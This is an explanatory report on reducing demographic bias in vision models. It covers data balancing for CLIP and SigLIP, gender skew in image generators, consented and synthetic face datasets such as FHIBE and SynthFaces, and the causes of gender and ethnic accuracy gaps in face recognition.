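M4 removed many pictures of people, and detections of "adult" fell by around 25%. This matters little for ImageNet, where few pictures are labelled as showing people, but about 40% of the images in the COCO retrieval test have captions that mention people. To check this explanation, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues randomly dropped pictures of people without trying to balance the data. Classification again improved and retrieval again got worse. The retrieval loss therefore seems to come from having fewer pictures of people, not from weaker gender associations.

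The performance loss disappeared in a later test with better data and a newer model. The researchers removed pairs whose captions matched their images poorly, then trained SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP but uses a different loss function, on 10 billion examples. The corrected data included the proxies.

| Measure | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Association bias on FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
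| Association bias on UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Association bias on MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO images with a correct caption in the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| Flickr images with a correct caption in the top five | 98.5% | 98.8% |

The researchers measured association bias by showing the model one man and one woman and asking which had a particular occupation, such as nurse. The score is the percentage-point difference between how often the model chose each gender, for the occupation with the largest difference. A score of 38.8 means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time, and 29.9 means about 65%. The improvement is useful, but considerable bias remained.

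Proxies had increased association bias in the CLIP tests, so balancing only gender and occupation might have worked better. The researchers also changed the filtering, model type and training length together, so the comparison does not show which change prevented the loss of accuracy. They concluded that balancing data helps but needs to be combined with other methods.

### SigLIP 2 and larger datasets

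Google DeepMind later used these filtering techniques for SigLIP 2, a family of models it released publicly. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report in *SigLIP 2* that representation bias fell from 35.5% in an original SigLIP model to 7.3% in a SigLIP 2 model of the same size. This means the original model chose "men" over "women" for about 85.5% of random images, and the new one did so for about 57.3%.

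SigLIP 2 also had a new training method and more multilingual data, so balancing may not account for the whole improvement. However, Xiao Wang and colleagues found that a larger multilingual dataset does not fix the problem by itself. They trained models on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion different image-text pairs without balancing them. Even with the largest dataset, the models labelled 85% to 87% of random images "male" rather than "female". This makes it more likely that balancing caused much of SigLIP 2's improvement.

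Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs did not reduce association bias either. The researchers tested pairs of occupations such as "nurse" and "doctor", and "secretary" and "manager". More data with the same skew gives a model more examples of the same associations.

The fairness results for SigLIP 2 include no score for association bias, which was the harder type to correct with M4. Tschannen and colleagues found little or no reduction in the accuracy gaps between richer and poorer households or between world regions.

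### Image generators

Occupational stereotypes remain common in image generators. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used four generations of Stable Diffusion to make 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. On average, the share of women in the models' pictures was 20 to 46 percentage points lower than in US workforce data. Women make up 48% of scientists in those data, but 82% to 99% of the generated scientists appeared male. The bias grew from version 1.5 to SDXL, then partly declined in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

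Gupta and Brown labelled gender with DeepFace, which gave a much higher share of men than FairFace did in the audit of Re-LAION. The true gap may therefore be smaller, but a labelling error of that size would not explain the whole gap for scientists.

*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) notes that OpenAI's secrecy about DALL·E makes it hard to tell whether differences between generators come from their data or their design. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did not test M4 on image generators.

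The developer of an image generator would probably have to label and balance activities, clothing and objects in the training data, as well as occupations. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes gender associations that go beyond occupation. Prompts for a person playing music mostly produced men, while details such as "pink" and reading were associated with women.

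Retraining a generator is also expensive, and outsiders cannot rebalance data they do not have. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) gives these as reasons to correct the output during generation. One such method, SelfDebias, reduced a measure of gender skew from 0.317 to 0.015 without gender labels, according to *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025).

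However, SelfDebias worsened FID, a standard measure of image quality, from 72.37 to 87.08. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of reference images, so a lower score is better. Part of the increase could reflect the change in gender balance if the reference images were skewed. But two other methods, which used information about gender, reduced the skew to 0.024 and 0.028 while slightly improving FID, so correcting gender shares does not necessarily make the images worse.

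## Adding photographs and synthetic images of under-represented groups

Removing, repeating and weighting images change how much each one counts, but they cannot add variety that the images lack. The invented dataset has 200 photographs of women over 60. Suppose that one older woman in ten wears a headscarf, one photograph in ten is dim and one in ten shows the face from the side. If these features are unrelated, one photograph in 1,000 combines all three. There is then an 82% chance that none of the 200 does, whatever weight each image gets. With 2,000 photographs, the chance falls to 14%.

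Weighting fails most clearly when a group has almost no images. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, tested group DRO, the adaptive weighting method, on CelebA's hair-colour task. With the usual training set, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%. When they skewed the set until blond women and non-blond men made up 99.9% of the images, worst-group accuracy fell to 27.2%, below the 31.7% of a network trained with no correction.

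A developer in this position needs more images of the missing groups. These can be real photographs or synthetic images made by a generator.

### FairFace

In 2019, Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo released FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 pictures from Flickr. They aimed for balance across seven ethnic categories: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Hickmon (2025) reports in *D3G* that this balance helped models classify faces in new datasets with more non-White people than usual.

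If FairFace's images were split evenly across its 126 combinations of ethnicity, gender and age, each would have about 860, but the audits described earlier found some groups under-represented and darker skin tones scarce.

The labels describe appearance, since Kärkkäinen and Joo used skin colour and other physical features as a stand-in for race. Hickmon warns that the annotators' biases may have affected the results. The categories follow US census practice.

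### BalancedFace

Bahiru and colleagues took no new photographs. After auditing five existing datasets, they pooled FairFace and UTKFace, added pictures from other public collections to fill the remaining gaps, and resampled the pool to even out 189 combinations of age, ethnicity and gender. They called the result BalancedFace. (BUPT-Balancedface is a different dataset with a similar name.)

They then trained the same small network on each dataset to classify gender. The table gives the share of each group's faces that it classified correctly.

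| Group | Women, FairFace | Women, BalancedFace | Men, FairFace | Men, BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 79.2% | 78.5% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| Black | 65.0% | 72.1% | 75.8% | 73.5% |
| East Asian | 84.5% | 81.0% | 68.2% | 74.1% |
| Indian | 75.5% | 77.3% | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 80.7% | 79.0% | 70.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest gap | 19.5 points | 8.9 points | 7.9 points | 6.5 points |

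The gap among women shrank by more than half. About two thirds of that change came from higher accuracy on Black women, and the rest from lower accuracy on East Asian women. The gap among men shrank only slightly. The gaps had been much larger with UTKFace as the training set, at 33.2 points for women and 27.5 for men.

The results for age were less consistent. Accuracy on women in their sixties was 57.9% with FairFace and 63.2% with BalancedFace, but 68.0% with UTKFace. With BalancedFace, accuracy on these women was still well below the 85.5% for men of the same age. BalancedFace made it possible to test the network on people over 70, for whom the other two models have no results. The network correctly classified 72.4% of the women and 80.0% of the men in this group.

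This comparison has several weaknesses. Bahiru and colleagues divided each dataset into its own training and test parts, so each model was apparently tested on different photographs. They mention only ordinary training when describing the experiment, but in their conclusion they credit a method that also penalises gaps between groups, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the data. The classifier was also weak even with BalancedFace, misclassifying between 19% and 29% of the faces in each group in the table, whereas the gender classifier that Lafargue and colleagues tested agreed with annotators on 97% of CelebA faces.

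If most of the baby photographs in a merged dataset come from one collection, a model can learn to recognise that collection's lighting and cropping instead of the age of the face.

### FHIBE

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a dataset of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Sony AI built it by asking people for their photographs and paying them.

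Outside companies recruited adult participants, who each signed a consent form and submitted up to ten photographs, either new or taken earlier. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. The companies had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the time worked, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that. Participants can withdraw their images at any time and keep the money, and Sony AI tries to replace a withdrawn image with a similar one. The researchers used an image generator to paint over bystanders and personal details such as number plates.

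FHIBE's geographic mix is very different from that of web datasets. Africa supplied 44.7% of its images and Europe supplied 4.4%. In COCO, an estimated 3.0% of images came from Africa.

Sony AI paid participants and aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that older people and people with lighter skin were still under-represented. Participants had to pass a short English test, and residents of mainland China and four US states could not take part. When the researchers combined age, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin type, they found 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each.

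The photographs were also less varied than web pictures, because people tended to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Xiang and colleagues report that FHIBE scored 69.6 on the Vendi score, a measure of visual variety. Two earlier datasets collected with consent scored 28.7 and 41.9, and three sets of web images scored between 86.2 and 151.2.

The companies supplied 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each. Sony AI kept just over a third of them, so each image in the final dataset cost about $30. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost another $450,000, which raises the total to about $74 per image. This excludes the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers over two to three years. At $30 each, the 400 million images that OpenAI used to train CLIP would cost $12 billion, although a larger project might pay less per image.

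### What FHIBE can be used for

FHIBE's terms allow only evaluation, with a narrow exception for training methods that detect or reduce bias. Developers therefore cannot use its images to fill gaps in an ordinary model's training set, but it can help them find out which images are missing.

Xiang and colleagues found that face-parsing models, which label each part of a face, did worse on older people. Much of the difference came from people with grey or white facial hair. Adding pictures of grey-bearded men would therefore be more useful than adding pictures of older people chosen at random.

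Three face verification models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, which the researchers traced to greater variation in hairstyle. They suggest making the models less sensitive to hairstyle instead of collecting more photographs of the group. The two approaches overlap, because one way to make a model less sensitive to hairstyle is to train it on images of the same women with different hairstyles.

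### Consent, fraud and exclusion

Even in this careful project, Xiang and colleagues rejected 5,855 images, a fifth of those submitted, because of problems with consent or copyright forms. They then removed another 3,848 because they suspected that the person who sent the picture was not the person in it.

Some of the suspicious photographs also appeared elsewhere on the internet. An automatic search led the researchers to remove all the images of 70 people. They later searched by hand for a random 400 of the remaining 2,017 people, found pictures of 14 online and removed those people too. An online match doesn't prove fraud, since people may post their own photographs. But if the same 3.5% rate held for the people not searched for by hand, more than 50 of them would also have pictures online.

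The attempt to correct the skew may have encouraged people to send in pictures of others, because the recruiting companies paid more for groups that were hard to find, such as older people. The images the researchers removed were more likely to show older people and people with lighter skin, two groups that ended up under-represented.

A developer who skips these checks could publish strangers' faces without their knowledge. The group labels could also be wrong, because someone who submits another person's photograph has to invent that person's age and ancestry. Using photographs from the web does not avoid the consent problem. Xiang and colleagues argue that a Creative Commons licence lets others reuse a photograph but does not settle the privacy of the people in it. Creators have withdrawn seven of the 27 earlier datasets that Xiang and colleagues reviewed, usually without explaining why.

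Another objection is that collecting more images of a marginalised group can add to the scrutiny its members already face, but leaving them out also does harm. Sony AI's *What If Fairness Started at the Dataset Level?* (2025) summarises the argument that people who are "unseen" in the data are more likely to be "mis-seen", meaning that AI systems misclassify or misrepresent them. Developers without suitable data may also stop checking for bias. These are good reasons to include people, but they do not justify collecting their images without permission.

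### How SynthFaces was made

Synthetic images offer a way to add faces without photographing more people. Karpukhin and colleagues built SynthFaces, a dataset of 150,000 such images, in four steps:

1. They chose an identity. They treated each face recognition template as a point on a sphere. Their model ID-Flow starts from a random point and moves it to where a face of the requested age, ethnicity and gender would lie. They did this about 28,000 times.
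2. They drew the face. An existing generator, Arc2Face, turned each template into a picture.
3. They checked the pictures. They removed about 3,000 with abnormal colours or levels of detail. Several AI models then voted on whether each face matched its requested labels and whether it had visible defects. A final filter removed faces that were too similar, leaving about 15,000 identities.
4. They placed each person in about ten scenes, using other image generators and captions from real datasets.

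The finished dataset was much closer to equal group shares than real ones, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.048, compared with 0.449 for FFHQ. However, the checks undid some of this balance because faces of some ages failed more often. They raised the divergence for age from 0.0001 to 0.121, about the same as for two groups split 74 to 26.

The fourth step could also create association imbalance. The researchers ignored ethnicity when matching captions to faces, to avoid ethnic stereotypes, but sorted captions by gender. Any gender stereotypes in the original captions may therefore reappear in the synthetic scenes.

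SynthFaces does not entirely avoid the consent problem either, because ID-Flow was trained on about 50,000 real faces from FFHQ, two other datasets and the internet. On average, the faces it generated were quite far from the nearest real one, but Karpukhin and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee of privacy.

### Models trained on SynthFaces

To test whether balanced synthetic faces make face recognition fairer, the researchers generated a separate set of 500,000 images showing 10,000 identities. They compared a network trained on it with two trained on earlier synthetic datasets. They set the false match rate to 0.1%, divided each ethnic group's false non-match rate by the overall rate, and recorded the highest ratio. A ratio of 1 means no group does worse than average. The table gives averages over five standard tests.

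| Training data | Highest ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Face | 1.531 | 93.5% |
| HyperFace | 1.280 | 88.4% |
| SynthFaces | 1.097 | 76.4% |

The SynthFaces model had the smallest relative gap but was by far the least accurate. Karpukhin and colleagues describe the change from Vec2Face as a 40% reduction, although their figures give 28%.

Low accuracy may explain part of the apparent fairness, because a model that fails often on every group can get a better score. If a system fails on 80% of matching pairs overall, no group's failure rate can be more than 1.25 times the overall rate, since no group can fail on more than 100% of pairs. If the system fails on 20%, a group's rate can be up to 5 times the overall rate. The SynthFaces and Vec2Face models also used different networks and numbers of images, so the test does not isolate the effect of balance.

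In another test, the researchers trained LLaVA, an existing image-and-text model, to identify people's gender, ethnicity and age. Training on SynthFaces raised its accuracy from 64.5% to 79.7% and reduced the average gap between groups from 17.6 to 13.8 points. Training on Vec2Face images lowered accuracy to 55.9% and widened the gap to 26.3 points. But the researchers tested each model on the same type of synthetic image it was trained on, so these results may not carry over to real photographs.

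### Combining synthetic and real images

In a study presented at AAAI 2026, Basu and colleagues tested their models on real images. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make 5,000 images of each group. In the simplest version, they described the group in a prompt, such as "photo of a male person with blond hair".

They also tried DreamBooth, which adapts a generator to a particular subject using a few example pictures. It works well for a single subject, such as one dog, but a group such as blond men includes many different people. The researchers therefore divided each group's photographs into clusters of similar pictures and adapted a separate generator to each cluster.

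They used CLIP to score how well each synthetic image matched its label and, where they had enough real photographs, how closely it resembled the group. They kept the highest-scoring 75%, which made accuracy on the worst-performing group about three points higher than choosing images at random. Finally, they trained a classifier on equal numbers of synthetic images from each group, then retrained only its last layer on the real photographs.

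The table gives worst-group accuracy for predicting hair colour in CelebA and gender in UTKFace. The ordinary version of the UTKFace task was already deliberately skewed, with 5,730 women, 103 men, 636 girls and 934 boys.

| Method | CelebA | CelebA, 99.9% skew | UTKFace | UTKFace, 99.9% skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 47.8% | 31.7% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 27.2% | 81.6% | 30.5% |
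| Synthetic images from prompts | 76.4% | 77.1% | 62.0% | 67.8% |
| Synthetic images from clustered DreamBooth | 84.1% | 81.8% | 76.0% | 60.5% |

With ordinary skew, group DRO did best on both tasks, and synthetic images generated from prompts gave worse results on UTKFace than no correction. With extreme skew, the synthetic images were far better. Developers who have a reasonable number of real photographs should therefore try weighting first and use synthetic images when a group is almost absent.

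The uncorrected result on CelebA is low, since Idrissi and colleagues tuned the training settings and reached 79.7% without balancing. The synthetic methods also benefited from a generator already trained on a huge number of web images. Neither point accounts for the collapse of group DRO. However, an equal number of new real photographs might have helped even more than the synthetic images did.

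Training on the real photographs and balanced synthetic images in two stages worked better than training on both at once. On CelebA, the two-stage method reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.1%, compared with 48.3% when the researchers mixed all the real photographs with the synthetic images. Choosing the mixture so that every group had the same total number of images gave 46.7%. On UTKFace, the first mixture reduced worst-group accuracy much less, from 76.0% to 74.8%.

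Basu and colleagues suggest that differences between real and synthetic images caused the drop. In a balanced mixture, most images of blond men would be synthetic, while many images of other people would be real. A network could then learn to predict hair colour from signs that an image is synthetic, which would not help it on real photographs. Training on synthetic images alone avoids this shortcut because the images of every group are synthetic.

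### Generated images without retraining

Hickmon's method, D3G, adds synthetic images when a model is in use and leaves its training data unchanged. CLIP normally recognises a doctor by comparing a photograph with the text "a photo of a doctor". D3G also generates pictures of doctors who differ in ethnicity, gender or age, and averages their embeddings. It then combines this average with the text's embedding and compares the photograph with the result.

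Hickmon tested the method on 2,000 photographs of people in ten occupations, from a dataset in which 80.6% of the people were men and 91.1% were White. The table shows the overall accuracy of CLIP alone and of D3G with five images per prompt.

| Task | What varied in the prompts | CLIP | D3G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Ethnicity | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Occupation | Gender | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Ethnicity | Gender | 28.6% | 33.6% |
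| Ethnicity | Age | 25.7% | 32.3% |

The gains for occupation are too small to be convincing. Hickmon tried text and image weights from 0 to 1 and reported the best result, apparently selecting it on the test photographs. A text weight of 1 is the same as using CLIP alone, so the best result could not be worse than the baseline.

The gains for ethnicity were larger, but accuracy remained low and very uneven. With prompts that varied gender and one image per prompt, D3G identified 73.1% of Black people correctly but only 18.1% of White people. The labels used to score these results came from the FairFace classifier, which also makes mistakes. Hickmon did not measure whether D3G narrowed the gaps between groups in recognising occupations, so the study offers little evidence that the method reduces bias.

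### How generators draw rare groups

The main risk of synthetic images is that the generator was also trained on skewed data. If that data included few older women, the generator may draw them inaccurately or give them nearly the same face. A dataset could then have equal group shares but much less variety within the groups the developer wanted to help.

Karpukhin and colleagues found many near-duplicate faces in SynthFaces before filtering, mainly in combinations of ethnicity and age that were rare in ID-Flow's training data. Their similarity filter removed the near-duplicates but could not create new faces to replace them.

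More detailed prompts can balance the groups in a synthetic dataset without making the faces more varied. The researchers generated 1,000 faces with Flux.2, a recent image generator, using a generic prompt, and another 1,000 by cycling through descriptions of different groups. The second method reduced the divergence from equal shares from 0.891 to 0.101. But the faces also became more alike, with the average distance between each face and its nearest neighbour falling from 0.257 to 0.201. ID-Flow scored 0.751 on this measure, which suggests that the choice of generator affects variety more than the prompt does.

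Basu and colleagues found similar problems with girls' faces. When they adapted a single generator to UTKFace's pictures of girls, its images covered a narrow range of ages and ethnic groups. Worst-group accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 76.0% with a separate generator for each cluster. Under extreme skew, they had too few pictures of girls and had to adapt the generator to pictures of boys. Some of the resulting images were black and white, some showed boys, and others did not resemble the dataset, and girls became the group with the lowest accuracy.

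The smallest group does not always get the worst synthetic images. In CelebA, blond men are the rarest of the four groups, but their synthetic images had a better FID (46.9) than those of non-blond women (58.7) or non-blond men (56.5). The comparison is not conclusive, because FID also depends on how varied the real photographs are.

Automatic checks may miss these failures. CLIP and the AI models that checked SynthFaces were also trained on existing images, so they may accept a stereotyped picture of an older woman and reject an unusual but realistic one. Checking each image separately also cannot detect a lack of variety, since a hundred nearly identical faces could all match their labels. Developers can compare the synthetic faces with one another, as Karpukhin and colleagues did, and test the trained model on real photographs of each group.

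Generating more images does not necessarily add variety. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures, Basu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between using 5,000 and 20,000 synthetic images. When extra synthetic images stop improving accuracy, a developer needs a better generator or new photographs of the under-represented group.

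## What balanced training data does to accuracy on faces

Balanced training data appears to help in gender classification. BalancedFace more than halved the error gap between women of different ethnic groups, although Bahiru and colleagues report a modest loss of overall accuracy. In face recognition, training on equal shares of each group has usually not produced equal accuracy, and the smallest gap has often come from an unequal mix. This suggests that unequal shares do not cause all of the error gaps between groups.

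### Five gender mixes

*How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), by Vítor Albiero, Kai Zhang and Kevin Bowyer, compares networks trained from scratch on five sets of images drawn from MS1MV2. Each set had about 22,500 people and 1.89 million images, but the share of women ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers tested each network on same-gender pairs of photographs. The table gives the true match rate, the share of matching pairs that the network recognised, for Caucasian faces in the MORPH police collection at a false match rate of 0.001%.

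| Women's share of training data | Men | Women | Men's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50% | 94.94% | 4.56 points |
| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% | 2.70 points |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% | 1.79 points |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% | 1.02 points |
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% | −6.80 points |

Raising women's share of the training data from none to half cut the network's rate of missed matches for women from 5.06% to 2.55%. Even with equal shares, the network missed matches for women at more than three times the rate for men (0.76%).

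The gap between men and women was smallest when women made up 75% of the training data, mostly because the network got worse on men. Compared with the equal mix, men's rate fell by 0.65 points and women's rose by only 0.12.

The network trained only on men recognised 99.50% of men's pairs, and the one trained only on women, with the same number of images, recognised 97.71% of women's pairs. This gap of 1.79 points is the same as with the equal mix, so something other than the number of images must cause it.

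The mix with 75% women also gave the smallest gap on the other three test sets. According to the paper's abstract, a mostly male set minimised the gap, but the paper's tables and conclusions contradict this. On IJB-B, a difficult set of celebrity pictures from the web, the equal mix gave the highest true match rates for both men (51.7%) and women (27.2%), but also the widest gap, 24.6 points. The mix with 75% women narrowed the gap to 14.0 points, but it did so by lowering the rate for both men (to 38.2%) and women (to 24.2%).

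These figures come from the most accurate set-up tested. The researchers repeated the experiment with a second dataset, VGGFace2, and with three loss functions, giving 24 combinations of training data, loss function and test set. Accuracy on men was highest with all-male training data in 20 combinations, but accuracy on women was highest with all-female data in only six. Networks often recognised women better when the training data also included some men.

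The researchers also compared the full MS1MV2, which has 3.74 million images of men and 1.89 million of women, with a version balanced by removing images of men. With the best loss function, balancing lowered the true match rate on MORPH's Caucasian faces from 99.39% to 99.09% for women and from 99.81% to 99.65% for men. With an older loss function, it raised both rates. Removing images can therefore reduce accuracy even for the group it is meant to help, depending on the loss function.

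The researchers trained each network only once, so differences as small as 0.12 points could be due to chance. The all-female sets also contained more people aged 16 to 29 and fewer aged 50 to 69 than the all-male sets. The researchers appear to have set a separate threshold for each gender. If so, the results do not show how often women and men would get false matches at a shared threshold.

### Eighty-nine ethnic mixes

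BUPT-Balancedface, a fairness dataset derived from MS-Celeb-1M, has 7,000 people in each of four categories: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Researchers often test networks trained on it with Racial Faces in the Wild, which has 6,000 pairs of photographs for each category. In 2021, Gwilliam and colleagues used both datasets to compare 89 ethnic mixes of training data. Every training set had 5,000 people with 18 images each. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs that a network correctly judged to show the same person or different people, and bias as the variance in accuracy across the four groups. The table gives some of the results.

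| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.53 |
| 30% African, others equal | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 8.24 |
| 60% African, others equal | 76.0% | 72.1% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 76.1% | 9.49 |
| All African | 78.9% | 71.1% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 8.77 |
| All Caucasian | 66.5% | 73.1% | 84.2% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 40.91 |
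| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 0.60 |

Gwilliam and colleagues highlight the second row, where a slight increase in African faces reduced the variance without changing the mean. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because 21 of the 22 skewed mixes closest to equal had a lower variance than the equal mix. The average variance across all 22 was 11.4, and one mix with 30% Caucasian faces had a variance of 11.40. A small skew in almost any direction seems unlikely to reduce bias, so the equal mix probably had an unusually high variance by chance.

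The mix with 60% African faces is better evidence because it raised accuracy on African faces by more than four points without lowering it for any other group. Even the all-African set had higher mean accuracy and lower variance than the equal mix, although accuracy on Caucasian faces fell by more than three points.

The last row shows why variance alone is an inadequate measure of fairness. This mix had the lowest variance of all 89, but its network was less accurate on every group than the network trained on the equal mix. Most of the reduction came from an 8.6-point drop in accuracy on Caucasian faces.

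Equal numbers of images may not provide equal amounts of useful information. In another test, the researchers trained networks on all 7,000 people from one category at a time and averaged five runs. On Asian pairs, the network trained on Asian faces scored 71.8%, below those trained on African faces (75.0%) and Caucasian faces (76.4%). One possible reason is that Asian and Indian faces tended to fill more of the picture in the training set than in the test set, while African and Caucasian faces were similar in size in both.

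Accuracy also depends on whether a developer balances the number of people or the number of photographs. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people per category and 10 images of each person, then added 12,500 images to one category at a time. Accuracy usually rose much more when the added images showed the same people than when they showed 1,250 new people. A dataset with the same number of images per group can therefore give one group an advantage.

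### Limits of the ethnic comparison

The four test sets may not be equally hard. According to Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Racial Faces in the Wild uses the most difficult pairs of different people within each ethnic group. If the hardest Asian pairs look more alike than the hardest Caucasian pairs, a network would score lower on Asian faces even if it had learned both groups equally well. Comparing two networks on the same pairs is still fair, but equal accuracy on all four sets may not be the right goal.

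Groups in a test set can also differ in how people face the camera. In *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, Wu and Bowyer (2023) point out that BUPT-Balancedface and two other balanced datasets do not control head pose. Varied poses are useful for training, but in a test set they can make comparisons between groups unreliable. Wu and Bowyer propose a test set that controls pose, brightness and image quality.

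Gwilliam and colleagues' networks were also weak by current standards, because each learned from only 90,000 images. They averaged about 75% on Racial Faces in the Wild, while a network that Linghu and colleagues tested averaged 95.4% after training on all of BUPT-Balancedface, which has over 1.3 million images. The mix that works best in a small dataset may not work best in a large one.

The four categories are broad, and each image had to go into one. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) proposes continuous ethnicity labels instead, and tests ways of using these labels to remove 3.5% to 50% of the people in a training set.

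### Hairstyle and visible face area

The test photographs may explain the remaining accuracy gaps if the number of training images does not. A recognition network usually receives a small square crop of fixed size. Long hair can cover the ears and the sides of the face, leaving fewer pixels in the crop that show identifying features. The network then has less to match between two photographs of the same woman, so their similarity score falls.

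*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review by researchers at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology, describes a test of this explanation. In MORPH, the face filled 25% to 45% of the crop for most women and 45% to 70% for most men. The researchers equalised the visible area in two steps:

1. They blacked out the parts of every image that rarely showed the face in pictures of women.
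2. For each picture of a woman, they chose the picture of a man whose visible face area overlapped most with hers.

After this change, the false non-match rate for African American and Caucasian women was the same as men's or slightly lower. In a set of Asian celebrities, the gap narrowed but did not close. The researchers did not retrain the network, which had been trained on the mostly male MS1MV2, so a shortage of women in the training data cannot be the main cause of the false non-match gap on MORPH. Women still had a higher false match rate, so hairstyle explains the gap in only one of the two kinds of error.

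### Make-up, expression and head position

Albiero and colleagues tested several other explanations by keeping only the photographs that met a given condition. They measured how well a network separated pairs showing the same person from pairs showing different people, using a statistic called d-prime:

*d*′ = (mean score for same person − mean score for different people) / √(average of the two variances)

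A higher d-prime means less overlap between the two sets of scores. The table shows how far men's d-prime exceeded women's in four datasets. "Level head" means the head was within five degrees of level, as measured by Microsoft's software.

| Photographs kept | MORPH, African American | MORPH, Caucasian | Notre Dame | Asian Faces Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.62 | 1.38 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
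| Neutral expression | 1.53 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Level head | 1.73 | 1.29 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Forehead not covered | 1.47 | 1.34 | 1.46 | Not tested |
| Women without make-up | Not tested | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

None of these conditions removed the gap. Women smiled more often in the photographs, and keeping only neutral expressions reduced the gap in every dataset. Head position made little difference.

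Excluding make-up had the largest effect, reducing the gap by 22% to 37%. Make-up can lower the similarity score for two photographs of the same woman if she wears it in only one, and these scores rose when make-up was excluded. Pairs of different women also scored as more similar on average without make-up, although researchers had suspected that similar make-up makes different women look alike. Excluding make-up therefore reduced missed matches but increased false ones.

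These subsets were fairly small. Only 394 Caucasian women in MORPH had a photograph without make-up. African Americans in MORPH were the only group with enough images to apply the other three conditions together, and in that group men's d-prime was still 1.48 higher than women's.

### Image quality, skin tone and face shape

Lighting is another possible cause of accuracy gaps between ethnic groups. Most earlier work gave each photograph one brightness value. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) also considers the difference in brightness between two photographs of the same person, since that can affect their similarity score even if both are clear. It compares pairs of photographs of Caucasian and African American women, balanced for face brightness.

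*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* summarises a test of whether darker skin itself causes false matches, using photographs of African American men in MORPH. The researchers compared pairs of different men whose scores were high enough to risk a false match with pairs whose scores were typical. If darker skin caused false matches, the high-scoring pairs would contain more men with darker skin. The mix of skin tones was nearly the same in both sets, and a second test with colour-corrected photographs gave the same result.

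This is evidence against skin tone as a cause of false matches, but not as a cause of missed matches. The sample also had almost no men with the two lightest skin types, so a difference between very light and dark skin is still possible.

The review also describes tests of whether face shape explains the gap between men and women. Men's faces are longer on average and vary more in height, which might make them easier to tell apart. The researchers measured faces with a 3D scanner and selected men and women with similar variation in height, then men and women with similar proportions. Neither step noticeably changed the gap. Wider faces also didn't produce clearly different scores from narrower ones.

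### Similarity between faces within a group

The visible-area study tested whether a network gives different women more similar templates than different men by taking one photograph per person and repeatedly merging the closest templates into clusters. Women's templates merged at smaller distances than men's, especially among African Americans, who also had the largest gender gap in false matches. Among the Asian celebrities, whose false match rates were almost the same for both genders, women's and men's clusters formed at similar distances.

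The distances in the test show that the network represents women's faces as more alike than men's, but they don't establish the review's conclusion that women's faces are inherently more similar. The network was trained mostly on men and may have learned fewer of the features that distinguish women.

Albiero and colleagues trained networks on gender-balanced versions of VGGFace2 and MS1MV2. Scores for matching and non-matching pairs were still closer together for women than for men, so unequal numbers of images did not fully explain the difference. But balancing the number of images does not balance their content, and if hair or make-up hides more of women's faces in the training images too, a network could still learn less from each image of a woman.

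### One threshold for everybody

Photographs of two different women tend to get higher similarity scores than photographs of two different men, so a shared threshold produces more false matches among women. In Albiero and colleagues' three datasets of controlled photographs, the threshold that gave men a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 gave women a rate of about 1 in 10,000. This tenfold difference does not appear in tests that set a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds would equalise false match rates in practice, but the system would need to know or guess each person's group.

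Linghu and colleagues found that the choice of measure can change which network looks fairer. They trained a smaller and a larger network on BUPT-Balancedface and tested both on Racial Faces in the Wild. With the best threshold for each ethnic group, accuracy varied less between groups for the larger network, with a standard deviation of 0.67 points against 0.93 for the smaller one. With one shared threshold, the larger network's false match and false non-match rates both varied more between groups.

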